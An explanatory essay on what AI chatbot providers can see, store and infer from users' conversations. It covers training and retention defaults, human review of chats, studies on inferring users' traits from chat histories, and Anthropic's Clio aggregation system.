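# Aggregated knowledge of users' reasoning as a source of power for AI providers

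## What AI providers can see of their users' reasoning

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude or Meta AI, is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. People use assistants to look things up, to write, and to think, for example by comparing options, asking for the case against a plan, or drafting a message they may never send. The company that runs the assistant, its *provider*, receives this text and normally stores it. Providers therefore hold a record of how very large numbers of people deliberate before they act. It is unclear how much power this record gives them over individuals, markets or politics, beyond what they already have as makers of capable and widely used software.

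Suppose a nurse is wondering whether to leave a hospital job. Her search log over three weeks might contain "private clinic nurse pay", "hospital notice period" and "pension transfer". Anyone who saw it could guess that she was thinking of leaving, but hardly why, or what was holding her back. Her social-media feed would probably show little more than a like on a post about burnout and a new contact at the clinic until she announced her decision. She might tell an AI assistant that a new manager has moved her to nights, that the clinic pays better but her husband's contract ends in June, and that she promised a colleague on maternity leave to stay until autumn. She asks the assistant to argue for staying. She then drafts a resignation letter, asks for a softer version, and asks whether she is being unfair. The chat log now contains her options, the order in which she dropped them and the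 objection that stopped her each time. It may well not contain her final decision. If she resigns and never tells the assistant, the company that runs her social network will find out before the AI provider does.

The legal scholar Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, uses a medical case to compare searching with chatting. One person types three words about headache and nausea into a search engine. Another tells a chatbot about three weeks of symptoms, a fear of something serious, a wife who does not know, and a specialist the user cannot afford until next month. Christakis calls this a difference in kind. That may be too strong, since a long run of searches also adds up to a story, but the search company has to piece it together, whereas the user tells it to the chat provider directly.

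A *chat log* is the stored record of a user's messages and uploads and the assistant's replies. *Reasoning data* is the part of the log that shows how someone reaches a decision. In the nurse's log, this includes her promise to the colleague and the second draft of the letter, but hardly her question about notice periods. A provider can use her log to build an *individual profile*, meaning whatever it knows or infers about one identifiable user. *Inference* here means deducing something she never stated, such as her age or her politics. A provider can also gain *aggregate knowledge* by analysing many logs together, for instance that nurses in one region who talk of leaving complain about shifts more than about pay. It can have either kind of knowledge without the other. A provider that removes every name has largely given up individual profiles but can still learn about the nurses as a group,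 so a promise to "de-identify" data restricts the provider less than it may appear to.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the company's developer conference on 29 September that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas* (Rocha, 2026). A month later Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, a gain of 350 million in a year, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (Xinhua, 2026) also reports the milestone, citing Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The two counts are not directly comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month is included in the monthly figure but missing from most weekly ones. Neither figure shows how many people use the assistant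 to help with decisions and how many use it for tasks such as translation.

### The path of a message

When the nurse sends her message, it travels to the provider's servers, where the model needs it in readable form to produce a reply. A few private processing systems aim to keep the text from the provider even there. Christakis lists other data that may accompany a message, including device and browser identifiers, the IP address, a rough location, the time and the account name. The provider also receives any files she attaches, such as her employment contract. OpenAI stores files uploaded through its Mac app in the cloud and ties them to the user's account, according to its article *How is data retained in the macOS app?*

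The provider then adds the exchange to her history. The period for which a provider keeps chat logs is called *retention*, and it can continue after the user deletes them.

Some of the content may also pass into *memory*, a feature that stores facts or summaries about a user and draws on them in later conversations. OpenAI's help pages describe two forms. Saved memories are details that the user asks ChatGPT to remember or that ChatGPT saves as useful context. The second form is information that ChatGPT derives from past chats, which changes as the system revises what is most useful to keep. OpenAI sets no separate limit on how much ChatGPT can refer to from past chats. If a user switches off this second form, OpenAI deletes the derived information within 30 days, but the original chats remain until the user deletes them too. Memory is the closest thing to an individual profile that a user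 can normally inspect, but it is only a summary, and the provider may still hold logs of the user's chats when the memory page is empty.

Automated programs called *safety classifiers* also score conversations for signs of abuse or danger. Each score is a small inference about the user, and it can last longer than the conversation. Christakis found that safety scores may persist for seven years.

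Employees or contractors of the provider may read a selection of chats, either to investigate a safety flag or to judge the quality of the replies. After that comes training, the process that adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it produces better text. Providers tend to describe this as helping to "improve" the product, and Christakis separates four activities under that word:

- training future models on the conversations themselves
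- tuning a finished model's behaviour, for example with ratings of its replies
- building the safety classifiers
- general product analysis and debugging

Training on the nurse's messages, along with everyone else's, slightly adjusts a very large set of numbers in the model. It does not store her dilemma under her name. But Christakis worries that a model may memorise distinctive passages, such as an unpublished argument, and reproduce them for a stranger.

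Product analysis matters more than training for aggregate knowledge, but it has received less attention. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman et al., 2025) quotes the relevant clauses from OpenAI's and Anthropic's privacy policies. OpenAI reserves the right to aggregate or de-identify personal data to analyse how people use its services and to conduct research. Anthropic reserves a similar right and lists the study of user behaviour among the purposes. These clauses do not show what either company has learned, but they mean that a provider could find out, for example, what nurses are worried about without breaking its own policy.

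Deletion is only partial. A user can remove a chat from view at once, but the provider erases its own copy later. Christakis found that some providers keep human-reviewed chats for up to three years after the user deletes them. A court can also order a company to keep logs it would otherwise erase. King and colleagues add that a provider may keep benefiting from deleted text through any model already trained on it.

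### Defaults, retention and human review

Two studies compare what providers allow themselves to do at these steps. King and colleagues at Stanford University hand-coded 28 documents from six American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), mostly against the principles of California's consumer privacy law. They used the policies of May 2025. Christakis examined five services between 1 and 23 February 2026, looking at settings screens and warnings as well as legal texts. Both studies cover OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

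The two studies agree about training. King and colleagues concluded that all six developers appear to train on consumer chats unless the user objects. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in the chat window because its written policies do not cover this. Anthropic was the exception until August 2025, when it announced a switch from opt-in to opt-out. The table gives Christakis's findings for the first five services and those of King and colleagues for the last three.

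| Service | Training on consumer chats | How a user refuses |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | On by default on all consumer plans | A switch in the settings; chat history stays. Clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down can still release that conversation |
| Gemini (Google) | Generally on while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Turning the setting off, which also stops Gemini from saving chats to the user's history. Google still stores them for up to 72 hours |
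| Claude (Anthropic) | On by default since September 2025 | A switch in the settings |
| Grok (xAI) | On by default | A privacy setting, which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can override |
| DeepSeek | Allowed by the policy; default unclear | Mentioned in the policy, with no clear path |
| Meta AI | On by default | No clear route |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | On by default, excluding the contents of uploaded files | An opt-out |
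| Nova (Amazon) | A notice in the chat window mentions improving AI models | Not specified |

Opting out of training is harder at some companies than at others. Gemini users who want to return to last week's conversation have to leave "Keep Activity" on, so they are likely to leave training on too. OpenAI users can turn training off without losing their past conversations, but rating a conversation with the feedback buttons quietly overrides that choice for that conversation. Many users know too little to weigh these choices. Christakis cites UK research in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks.

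Providers' retention practices vary more than their training practices. King and colleagues classed Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely, and found that all six developers appear to keep at least some chat data without a time limit, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks. Google's default was 18 months, which users could change to three or 36 months. Anthropic keeps chats for 30 days if the user refuses to let them be used for training and for five years otherwise, although deleting a conversation overrides the longer period. Five years of reasoning data would cover the nurse's hospital job, her next job, and whatever she confided in between.

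All five providers in Christakis's comparison reserve the right to have people read conversations. Only Google warns users in the interface itself, in Gemini, not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see.

Both studies describe what companies say in public and do not audit what happens on their servers. A provider may do less than its policies allow. It may also do things that its documents describe too vaguely for an outsider to recognise, and Christakis counts that vagueness as a finding.

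### Project Lily

In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) reported for the technology news site 404 Media in September 2026 that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. Cox had seen leaked internal documents and some of the prompts. The contractors rate and criticise the assistant's replies to make it flatter users less and stop presenting itself as human. They can be shown a whole conversation, and some conversations include sensitive personal details.

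OpenAI said that contractors do not see usernames and that it tries to remove personal information first, but accepted that sensitive details can still get through. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that reviewers can also see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. Constantin also cites OpenAI's own warning, on its page for the filtering model it uses, Privacy Filter, that the model can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when context is short. Removing the nurse's username would not hide her from anyone who works at her hospital if the screen still showed the hospital, her shift pattern and her colleague's leave. King and colleagues describe a similar case in which reporters identified at least one person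 from conversations that Meta's contract workers had shared with them.

404 Media also asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer before the article appeared, but afterward pointed to a help page. King and colleagues had found a discussion of human review in OpenAI's policies more than a year earlier, so the company had disclosed the practice, but where few users would see it while typing. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review for users who have the relevant setting on, and said that it removes account identifiers first. This may be the training setting, which Christakis found was on by default.

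Cox's report is strong evidence that outsiders, whose job was to grade the assistant, routinely read complete conversations. Nothing in the published account indicates that OpenAI used the reviews to build user profiles or study what groups of people think.

### Beyond the chat window

A chat log contains only what someone chose to put into the chat. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced Computer History, an optional feature for Mac computers that also records activity outside the chat, including clicks, keystrokes and switches between applications (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes*). It turns these events into a timeline of summaries and lists the apps and websites that contributed to each, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT's new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity*. A user can then ask ChatGPT what they were working on yesterday.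 If a nurse switched the feature on and wrote her resignation letter in a word processor, OpenAI's systems could process traces of the letter even if she never pasted it into a chat.

Several limits considerably narrow what OpenAI can see. The feature does not capture screenshots, sound or private browsing windows, iGeeksBlog reports. Event files stay on the Mac for up to 48 hours. OpenAI processes them on its servers to generate the memories, then deletes them unless the law requires it to keep them. The memories are stored on the user's Mac as unencrypted text files. OpenAI says it does not train on those files, but TweakTown points out that when ChatGPT uses one in a later conversation, OpenAI can train on that conversation if the user's settings allow it. The feature is off by default and available only on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, and users can exclude particular apps and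 sites, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT запам'ятає вашу роботу на Mac* (2026). It is not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

The lasting record on OpenAI's side is smaller than "logs your keystrokes" suggests, and the users are a small part of the 1.2 billion. OpenAI also offers "browser memories", built from the web pages a person visits. One of its examples is a note that the user is planning a trip to Big Sur, with the names of the sites they consulted. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* adds that Google has said it will train its AI on photos and other material that people upload through Search, unless they opt out. Still, these sources give a provider glimpses of the work around a conversation, including some outcomes that chat logs lack.

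### Business accounts and programmers' access

Most of these findings concern ordinary consumer accounts. Companies can buy business plans with different terms, or connect their own software to a model through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets one program send text to another and receive a reply. King and colleagues found that AI developers typically leave enterprise customers' data out of training. OpenAI, for example, treats organisations as opted out unless they opt in. King and colleagues argue that this creates two tiers, in which businesses get privacy by default while consumers must seek it out or cannot have it.

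Much of what people say to AI models reaches the provider through another company's product, by way of an API. Rijo reports that Google's API traffic reached nearly 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute in the autumn of 2026, up 40% in three months. When someone types into an airline's help window, the airline has a log of the conversation, but the model's provider may know only that the airline is a customer. A provider that draws its aggregate knowledge from consumer chats will miss much of this traffic.

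However, a promise not to train on users' text doesn't rule out seeing it. The text still passes through the provider's servers, and the contract determines how it is handled there and for how long.

### How exclusive the view is

An AI provider's view of its users' reasoning is not literally unique, although people who worry about these records sometimes describe it that way.

People can spread their thinking over more than one assistant. In January 2026, according to figures Christakis cites from the analytics firm Similarweb, ChatGPT received 64.5% of visits to AI chatbot websites and Gemini 21.5%, with no other service above 4%. Although these shares do not show how many people use both, they make it plausible that OpenAI holds most but not all of a typical user's conversations. A smaller group of technically skilled people run freely downloadable models on their own computers, so no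 provider receives those conversations.

What users write is also incomplete and sometimes untrue. Christakis notes that people unsure about confidentiality hold back key details, while others say too much because they wrongly believe the chat is private. The nurse may be asking on her sister's behalf or writing a short story. She may have decided weeks ago and want only reassurance, in which case the pros and cons in the log justify her decision after the fact. Such logs are evidence of users' reasoning, but their quality varies, and a provider that took them at face value would often be mistaken.

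Other parties also get copies of users' conversations. A browser extension with permission to read the pages a person visits can copy a conversation from the screen. TweakTown warns that other programs on the same Mac account could read the Computer History files. Some users publish chats without fully intending to. King and colleagues recount that OpenAI let search engines index conversations that people had shared by link, then withdrew the feature after protests. Cox's article shows that leaked prompts had also reached a newsroom.

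The large AI providers combine depth and scale in a way that seems to have no close equivalent. They have the written deliberation of hundreds of millions of people, in a form that software can search and summarise. A friend or therapist may understand a user far better than OpenAI does, but knows only a handful of people. A data broker or search company covers many millions, but sees mostly the traces of their decisions. The providers' knowledge is divided among several competing companies.

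### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that these records confer power comes down to four premises:

1. Providers see reasoning that others do not see.
2. They can turn what they see into knowledge, about one person or about many.
3. This knowledge lets them change what other people do or get.
4. Safeguards do not reliably stop them.

The weaker claim just given about what providers can see holds, but seeing users' reasoning does not automatically produce knowledge. A company can store a billion conversations without understanding any of them, and the policies quoted earlier establish only that some providers may analyze them. The main question is whether that analysis reveals anything a provider could not have learned from surveys, sales figures or search trends.

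Testing the claim about changing what people do requires comparing the assistant with the same assistant without the knowledge. If ChatGPT could persuade the nurse to take the clinic job without knowing anything about her past, her log added nothing. The words "or get" cover cases without persuasion. For example, a company that knows which staff are about to leave could use that in a negotiation, and the nurse could get a worse offer without changing her mind about anything.

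Most of the disagreement about safeguards is over whether they are reliable. A provider can keep a promise for years and remain free to withdraw it, as Anthropic's change of default in 2025 illustrates. Christakis distinguishes protections that depend on a promise from those that depend on a technical constraint, and proposes a technically enforced "Sealed Mode" for sensitive conversations, with no training, no advertising and as little human access as possible. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Axios that without strong privacy protections, companies will find it hard to resist the incentive to make money from such knowledge. Her forecast is about companies' motives, and someone could accept it and still think that contracts, regulators and the fear of losing customers are enough to restrain them.

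All four premises must hold for the same route. Proof that a provider can profile one person is weak evidence for a claim about markets, and a finding that contractors read chats to grade an assistant does not show that anyone used those chats against the people who wrote them.

### The experiment of the vanished logs

Proof that providers have great influence would not show where that influence comes from. *Control of the channel* is power that comes from deciding what the assistant says, whether or not the company keeps logs. *Model capability* is power that comes from the model's own abilities, such as its skill at arguing. A *knowledge advantage* is power that the provider would lose if it lost its chat logs and everything it had learned from them.

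A thought experiment helps to separate them. If every log and everything learned from it vanished tonight, what power would remain tomorrow?

An AI provider would keep much of its power to influence users even if it had no records of their reasoning. Suppose a chain of clinics pays the provider to have the assistant mention its vacancies whenever a nurse talks of leaving her job. This is *steering*, moving a user toward a choice that serves the provider or a paying third party, and it requires only control of the channel. If the assistant also argues for the clinics better than a human recruiter would, most of that skill would remain too, because it is part of the model's capability. Now suppose the assistant avoids mentioning an absent colleague because two earlier conversations show that thinking about the colleague stops the nurse from leaving. Without records, the provider would lose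 that ability, along with its knowledge that nurses across her region are preparing to leave, which a staffing agency might pay for.

In this test, "everything learned from it" includes whatever a model gained from training on chats and on the ratings of contractors like those in Project Lily. Strictly applied, the test would remove those gains and make future models somewhat worse, and that loss would count as knowledge advantage even though nobody had learned anything about a particular user. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered similar deletions on a small scale. King and colleagues report that it made three companies, none of them a large chatbot developer, delete both personal information and the algorithms they had trained on it.

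Another difficulty is that users would begin refilling the logs at once. The nurse might explain her whole situation again tomorrow in a single message, and the assistant could use all of it during that conversation. The provider needs no archive to use what she supplies on the spot, so that advantage comes from controlling the channel. The archive adds what she does not repeat, such as objections she has stopped mentioning and drafts she abandoned, along with what the provider has learned from other people in her position. Because people keep coming back, a provider that controls the channel can rebuild much of a lost knowledge advantage within months.

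If the provider instead kept every log but lost the assistant, it could still sell the finding about the nurses, but it could no longer choose what to leave unsaid to this one. Doing that requires both the log and the assistant, so there is no sensible way to credit a share of the effect to each. The best available measure is to run the same assistant on the same model with and without the user's history, and see how far the results differ.

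## What a chat history reveals about one person

The nurse told the assistant that she had promised a colleague to stay until autumn. She never gave her age, but her question about moving a pension suggests that this isn't her first year at work. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes extracting what a user wrote from inferring what the user left out. The assistant can extract the promise from her messages, but it has to infer her age, and it can get that wrong without anyone noticing.

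ChatGPT's memory feature shows some of what a deployed system extracts from its users' chats. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 saved memories from the accounts of 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had donated their data. In 96% of cases, they found no request from the user to remember anything. They also found that 52% of the memories described a state of mind, most often a wish or a goal. One recorded a user's fear of failure when making major career decisions.

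Most of this came straight from the users. When Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the memories with the conversations, it rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. For instance, a request for bands like Nirvana had become a memory that the user likes Nirvana. A provider can therefore often learn what someone fears or intends by summarising what they wrote. Inference matters more for what people leave out, and most experiments have tested it on demographic facts, which are easy to check.

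### Guessing age, gender and country

The most detailed test on real chat logs is Zaman and Garimella's *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026). They collected complete ChatGPT histories from people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with survey answers about who they were.

In the study, a language model found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. Work and education made up a quarter of these disclosures, followed by lifestyle (19%) and mood or state of mind (12%). Few people stated their age (1.5%), political views (1.5%) or gender (0.3%). The median user disclosed something within the first 14% of their chat history. The 34.5% is probably too high, because the model was instructed to assume that a question concerns the person asking unless they clearly say otherwise. If the nurse had been asking on her sister's behalf, the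 model could have counted the sister's troubles as the nurse's own.

For the main test, Zaman and Garimella dropped very short histories, which left 1,057 people. They then used Llama 3.3 70B, a freely downloadable model well behind the best of 2026, to remove every message in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The same model guessed each user's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages. It made each guess 20 times, starting with the first 5% of the history and adding 5% at a time.

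The guesses were scored with *F1*, which combines two rates. Of the people the model labelled as women, 76% were women (its *precision*), and it found 50% of all the women in the study (its *recall*). F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or about 0.6 here. A perfect score is 1, and a low value for either rate pulls the score down. Each overall score below is an average weighted by group size, so a model can score well overall while failing a small group completely.

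| Attribute | Always guessing the largest group | Classifier trained on words and style | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

Llama had no training on these users, whereas the classifier had learned from labelled histories. But Llama's gains were uneven. It barely beat the classifier on age, and although it got gender right for 76% of users, always guessing "man" would have been right for about 66%.

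The country score is the highest and also the hardest to interpret. The filter's instructions did not mention location, and the paper is inconsistent about whether other software removed place names from the text that Llama read. If a question about dentists in Lagos stayed in, Nigeria was easy to guess. Llama could also identify Brazilians because they wrote in Portuguese.

Llama's mistakes followed a pattern. It labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. It did not correctly identify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over. It placed only 53% of Pakistani users in Pakistan, and when it named a country outside the four in the study, it chose the United States or the United Kingdom 91% of the time. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of Llama's explanations for its guesses and found that it associated technical topics with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent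 English with Americans and current interests with young people. A model's explanations don't always reflect how it reached its answers, but these were consistent with its errors. A woman in Lahore who writes software is therefore harder to profile than a man in Delhi who does the same, and a provider relying on such guesses would repeatedly get her wrong.

From the first 5% of each user's messages, Llama guessed gender correctly for 73% of users. The remaining messages added only three percentage points for gender, but they raised accuracy from 59% to 81% for country and from 43% to 52% for age. A provider that lost its archive could guess most users' gender again after a few conversations.

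### The same people on Google and YouTube

For 212 of the Indian participants, Zaman and Garimella also obtained Google Search, YouTube search and YouTube viewing histories. They ran the same procedure on each record separately and added four attributes. The table shows the F1 scores, with the best in each row in bold.

| Attribute | ChatGPT | Google Search | YouTube searches | YouTube viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
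| Age bracket | **0.54** | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Education | **0.78** | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Voting preference | **0.52** | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Gender | 0.88 | **0.90** | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Monthly income | 0.56 | **0.62** | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 | **0.83** | 0.72 |

Chats did best on age, education and voting preference, which Zaman and Garimella attribute to the context people give when they explain themselves. Searches did better on traits that a single query can reveal. For example, people look up prayers and rituals on YouTube, which indicates their religion more directly than a long conversation about work. Income was hard to guess from any source because well-paid people also search for ordinary things.

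Most of the gaps are small enough that chance could explain them in a group of 212. The results for gender are nearly equal, though 174 of the 212 people were men. The comparison gives little reason to think that chats are uniquely revealing about demographics, and Google could learn most of these facts about its users before it had a chatbot.

### Political views from non-political talk

Voting preference was among the hardest attributes to guess in the Indian data. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger results from public posts by Americans. The study covered about 3,500 users of the debating site Debate.org who called themselves Republicans or Democrats, and about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments were popular in a conservative or a Democratic forum. GPT-4o guessed each person's side from their posts on non-political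 topics.

GPT-4o inferred people's political leaning from their texts with an F1 of 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. A single Reddit text gave only 0.606, but the score rose when Lee and colleagues took a majority vote across each person's texts on which the model was most confident. On Debate.org, texts about religion were nearly as revealing as texts about politics, while those about sport, music and fashion revealed less. Names such as Tesla and Taylor Swift also hinted at political leaning.

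However, everyone in the sample had already taken a side, and many had expressed their views strongly enough to win approval from others on that side, so the study can't show how well a model would recognise someone who is undecided. People asking an assistant to fix a spreadsheet may also leave fewer clues than people arguing in a forum.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, a small study of real chats, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then asked two models to describe each student's politics from the log. The students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's description as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. Both models read the same conversations, so the gap reflects differences between the models, including how willing each was to guess. Both often declined to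 guess, probably because the chats contained little about politics. They did better on personality. "Somewhat accurate" is a lenient standard, since many people would accept a vague description of moderate views.

### From traits to reasoning

Correctly guessing that the nurse is a woman of about 35 does almost nothing to explain why she hasn't resigned. Millions of people share her age and sex, but few have made the same promise. Demographic guesses can help an advertiser choose an audience and may suggest which worries are common in a group, but they are weak evidence of how one person reasons. Studies of personality, values and openness to persuasion come closer to showing that.

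*Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) reports on classifiers trained on 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. The classifiers sorted people into three levels of each personality trait and beat chance in several cases, but not all. The best-known result is for extraversion, where accuracy was 44% above the baseline in conversations about relationships and personal reflection. That gain is relative, so if the baseline were 40%, accuracy would be about 58%. A Euronews article, *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026), gave the accuracy as "up to 60 percent", which describes the most favourable cases.

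Other work on personality has had mixed results. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) compared three models' guesses with questionnaire scores from 555 people who had talked about recent emotional and social experiences. They concluded that the models were still limited at this task and urged caution about clinical uses. An earlier experiment, *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), found that a chatbot inferred personality most accurately when instructed to draw out revealing information. A provider that controls what its assistant asks can do the same without an archive of past chats.

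People appeal to their values when they make choices, so values are closer to reasoning than personality is. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat for about a month with a bot that behaved like a curious friend. A model then filled in a 57-question values survey on each person's behalf. Its answers correlated moderately with the person's own (about 0.58, where the maximum is 1). It gave the same answer as the person 30% of the time and came within one step on the six-point scale 64% of the time.

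The errors show a weakness likely to affect any chat log, which is that people don't always mention what matters to them. One participant had never mentioned national security, so the model predicted that he cared little about it, but he had scored it 5 out of 6. After reading the model's explanation, he began to doubt his own answer. Another participant gave nature the top score, and the model predicted a 2. If the nurse never mentions money to the assistant, pay may be unimportant to her, or so obviously important that she sees no need to bring it up.

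Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that drew more specific inferences from the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users, and had the users rate 215 of them. The users judged 77% accurate. Among the errors, for example, the tool treated a detail in a job advertisement that one applicant had pasted in as a fact about the applicant, and it inferred a habit from another user's single request. Participants picked about half of the rated inferences themselves and the tool added the ones it scored as most sensitive, so the 77% isn't a general accuracy rate.

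The participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was 4 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 found at least one inference uncomfortable. Comfort fell to 1.7 for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. One woman read that she might be socially isolated and said, "Oh, my God, it knows." Participants were fairly comfortable with the AI company using the inferences to improve conversations (3.75), but much less comfortable with advertisers using them (2.58) or outside tools acting on them (2.34). Opinions like these put more pressure on a company that sells inferences than on one that keeps them for its own use.

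The study closest to the nurse's dilemma measured openness to persuasion directly. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a claim with GPT-5 and rate their agreement from 0 to 100 after each of its messages. Some people brought their own decisions, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. The 84 conversations the researchers traced fell into two groups. Ratings moved by about 4 points on average in 44 of them and by about 44 points in the other 40, where most of the change came early and some of it reversed later.

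Knowing in advance which group someone belonged to would be valuable to a provider. But Moore and colleagues found this out by asking people for ratings after every message, and an ordinary chat log contains no such ratings. It might contain traces, such as an objection that the nurse raises less firmly the second time, but their experiment doesn't show whether a model could use these to predict whose views will shift. They found that ordinary language models were poor stand-ins for the people being persuaded. A judge model scored the stand-ins' behaviour at about 65 out of 100 for human likeness, against 80 for real participants. A simulator with an explicit map of related beliefs scored 81, but it imitated people in general and was not built from anyone's chat history.

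Chat logs contain a lot of people's written reasoning, and there is moderate evidence that models can infer values and personality from them. There is much weaker evidence that models can predict one person's next decision or which argument would change it.

### A list of undecided voters

Even a fairly good classifier can produce a list that is mostly wrong if the people it is meant to find are rare. As an invented example, suppose a provider has 1,000,000 users, of whom 5% are undecided voters, and a classifier finds 70% of the undecided but also wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. It would flag 225,000 people, of whom 35,000, or about 16%, are undecided.

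| | Undecided | Decided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35,000 | 190,000 | 225,000 |
| Not flagged | 15,000 | 760,000 | 775,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 35,000 of the 225,000 people on the list, about 16%, are undecided. The classifier is right about most users, but decided voters outnumber undecided ones by 19 to 1, so even a modest error rate among decided voters puts more of them on the list than undecided voters.

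The list could still be useful to a campaign that sends cheap messages. Someone on it is about three times as likely to be undecided as a user picked at random, and the campaign could reach 70% of undecided users by messaging less than a quarter of all users. If a message costs one cent, the cost of reaching each undecided voter falls from 20 cents to about 6. The 190,000 people on the list who aren't undecided would see an advertisement that doesn't interest them.

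The list is less useful when mistakes do harm. It contains more than five decided voters for every undecided one, so if the message annoys loyal supporters enough that some stay at home, the campaign may lose more votes than it gains. The list would also be a poor basis for decisions about individuals. An employer with an equally accurate list of staff expected to resign would be wrong about five people in six, and might pass them over for promotion as a result.

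A second check can improve the list. If another classifier had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 62,500 people would pass both, and 39% of them would be undecided. But independence is a strong assumption. Llama failed to identify older users even with their entire histories, so running it again on more of the same text would mostly repeat the error. Asking people directly would work better, and a company that runs an assistant can do that during a conversation.

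The same unreliable classifier can be much better at estimating how many voters are undecided than at identifying them. If the provider knows both error rates, for example from a survey of a few thousand users, it can calculate the true share from the 22.5% that the classifier flagged. Subtracting the 20% false-alarm rate and dividing by the 50-point gap between the 70% detection rate and the false-alarm rate gives 5%. The estimate is sensitive to errors in these rates, so a provider that put the false-alarm rate at 18% would get almost 9%.

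## What can be learned from millions of conversations together

The 5% share of undecided voters in the last example is a *base rate*, the frequency of something in a whole group. The provider can calculate it only by analysing many logs together, and repeating the count every week gives a trend. With enough logs, the provider can also find rare patterns, such as several hundred accounts sending oddly similar requests. Where the assistant has answered the same worry in different ways, the provider can compare what people did after each answer.

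Sensitive subjects tend to make up a small share of conversations. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 3.3% to 3.9% of conversations in two public chat collections were political. OpenAI's researchers found that 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations sought advice on relationships and feelings or discussed personal reflections, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*. At that rate, a sample of a million conversations would still include 19,000 of them.

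### Clio, step by step

Nobody can read a million conversations, so providers have models do it. The best documented system is Anthropic's Clio, which the company has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A small model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details. Ordinary software adds simple facts such as the number of messages.
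2. Another model turns each answer into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into a preset number of groups, often thousands.
3. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
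5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. Clio files the groups under broader headings. Analysts see the titles, descriptions and sizes, and can check how a group varies by language or over time.

In its first step, Clio might summarize the nurse's three weeks of doubt as "the user wants help deciding whether to leave a hospital job". That summary would leave out her promise to the colleague and put her in a group about career advice. If an analyst instead asked "What is holding this user back?", the answer might be "a promise to a co-worker", and users would be grouped by kind of objection instead of kind of task. Whether Clio produces aggregate knowledge of people's reasoning therefore depends on what its operators ask.

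Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analyzing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so analyzing a million would have cost about $490 at 2024 prices.

Clio's results are fairly accurate for broad topics. In one test, it sorted 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages into 20 topics and got 94% right, compared with 5% for random guessing. Claude had written these conversations, and they were probably tidier than real ones. Reviewers also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. People weighing a hard decision often have conversations like these, so Clio may summarize users' reasoning less accurately than it summarizes conversations overall.

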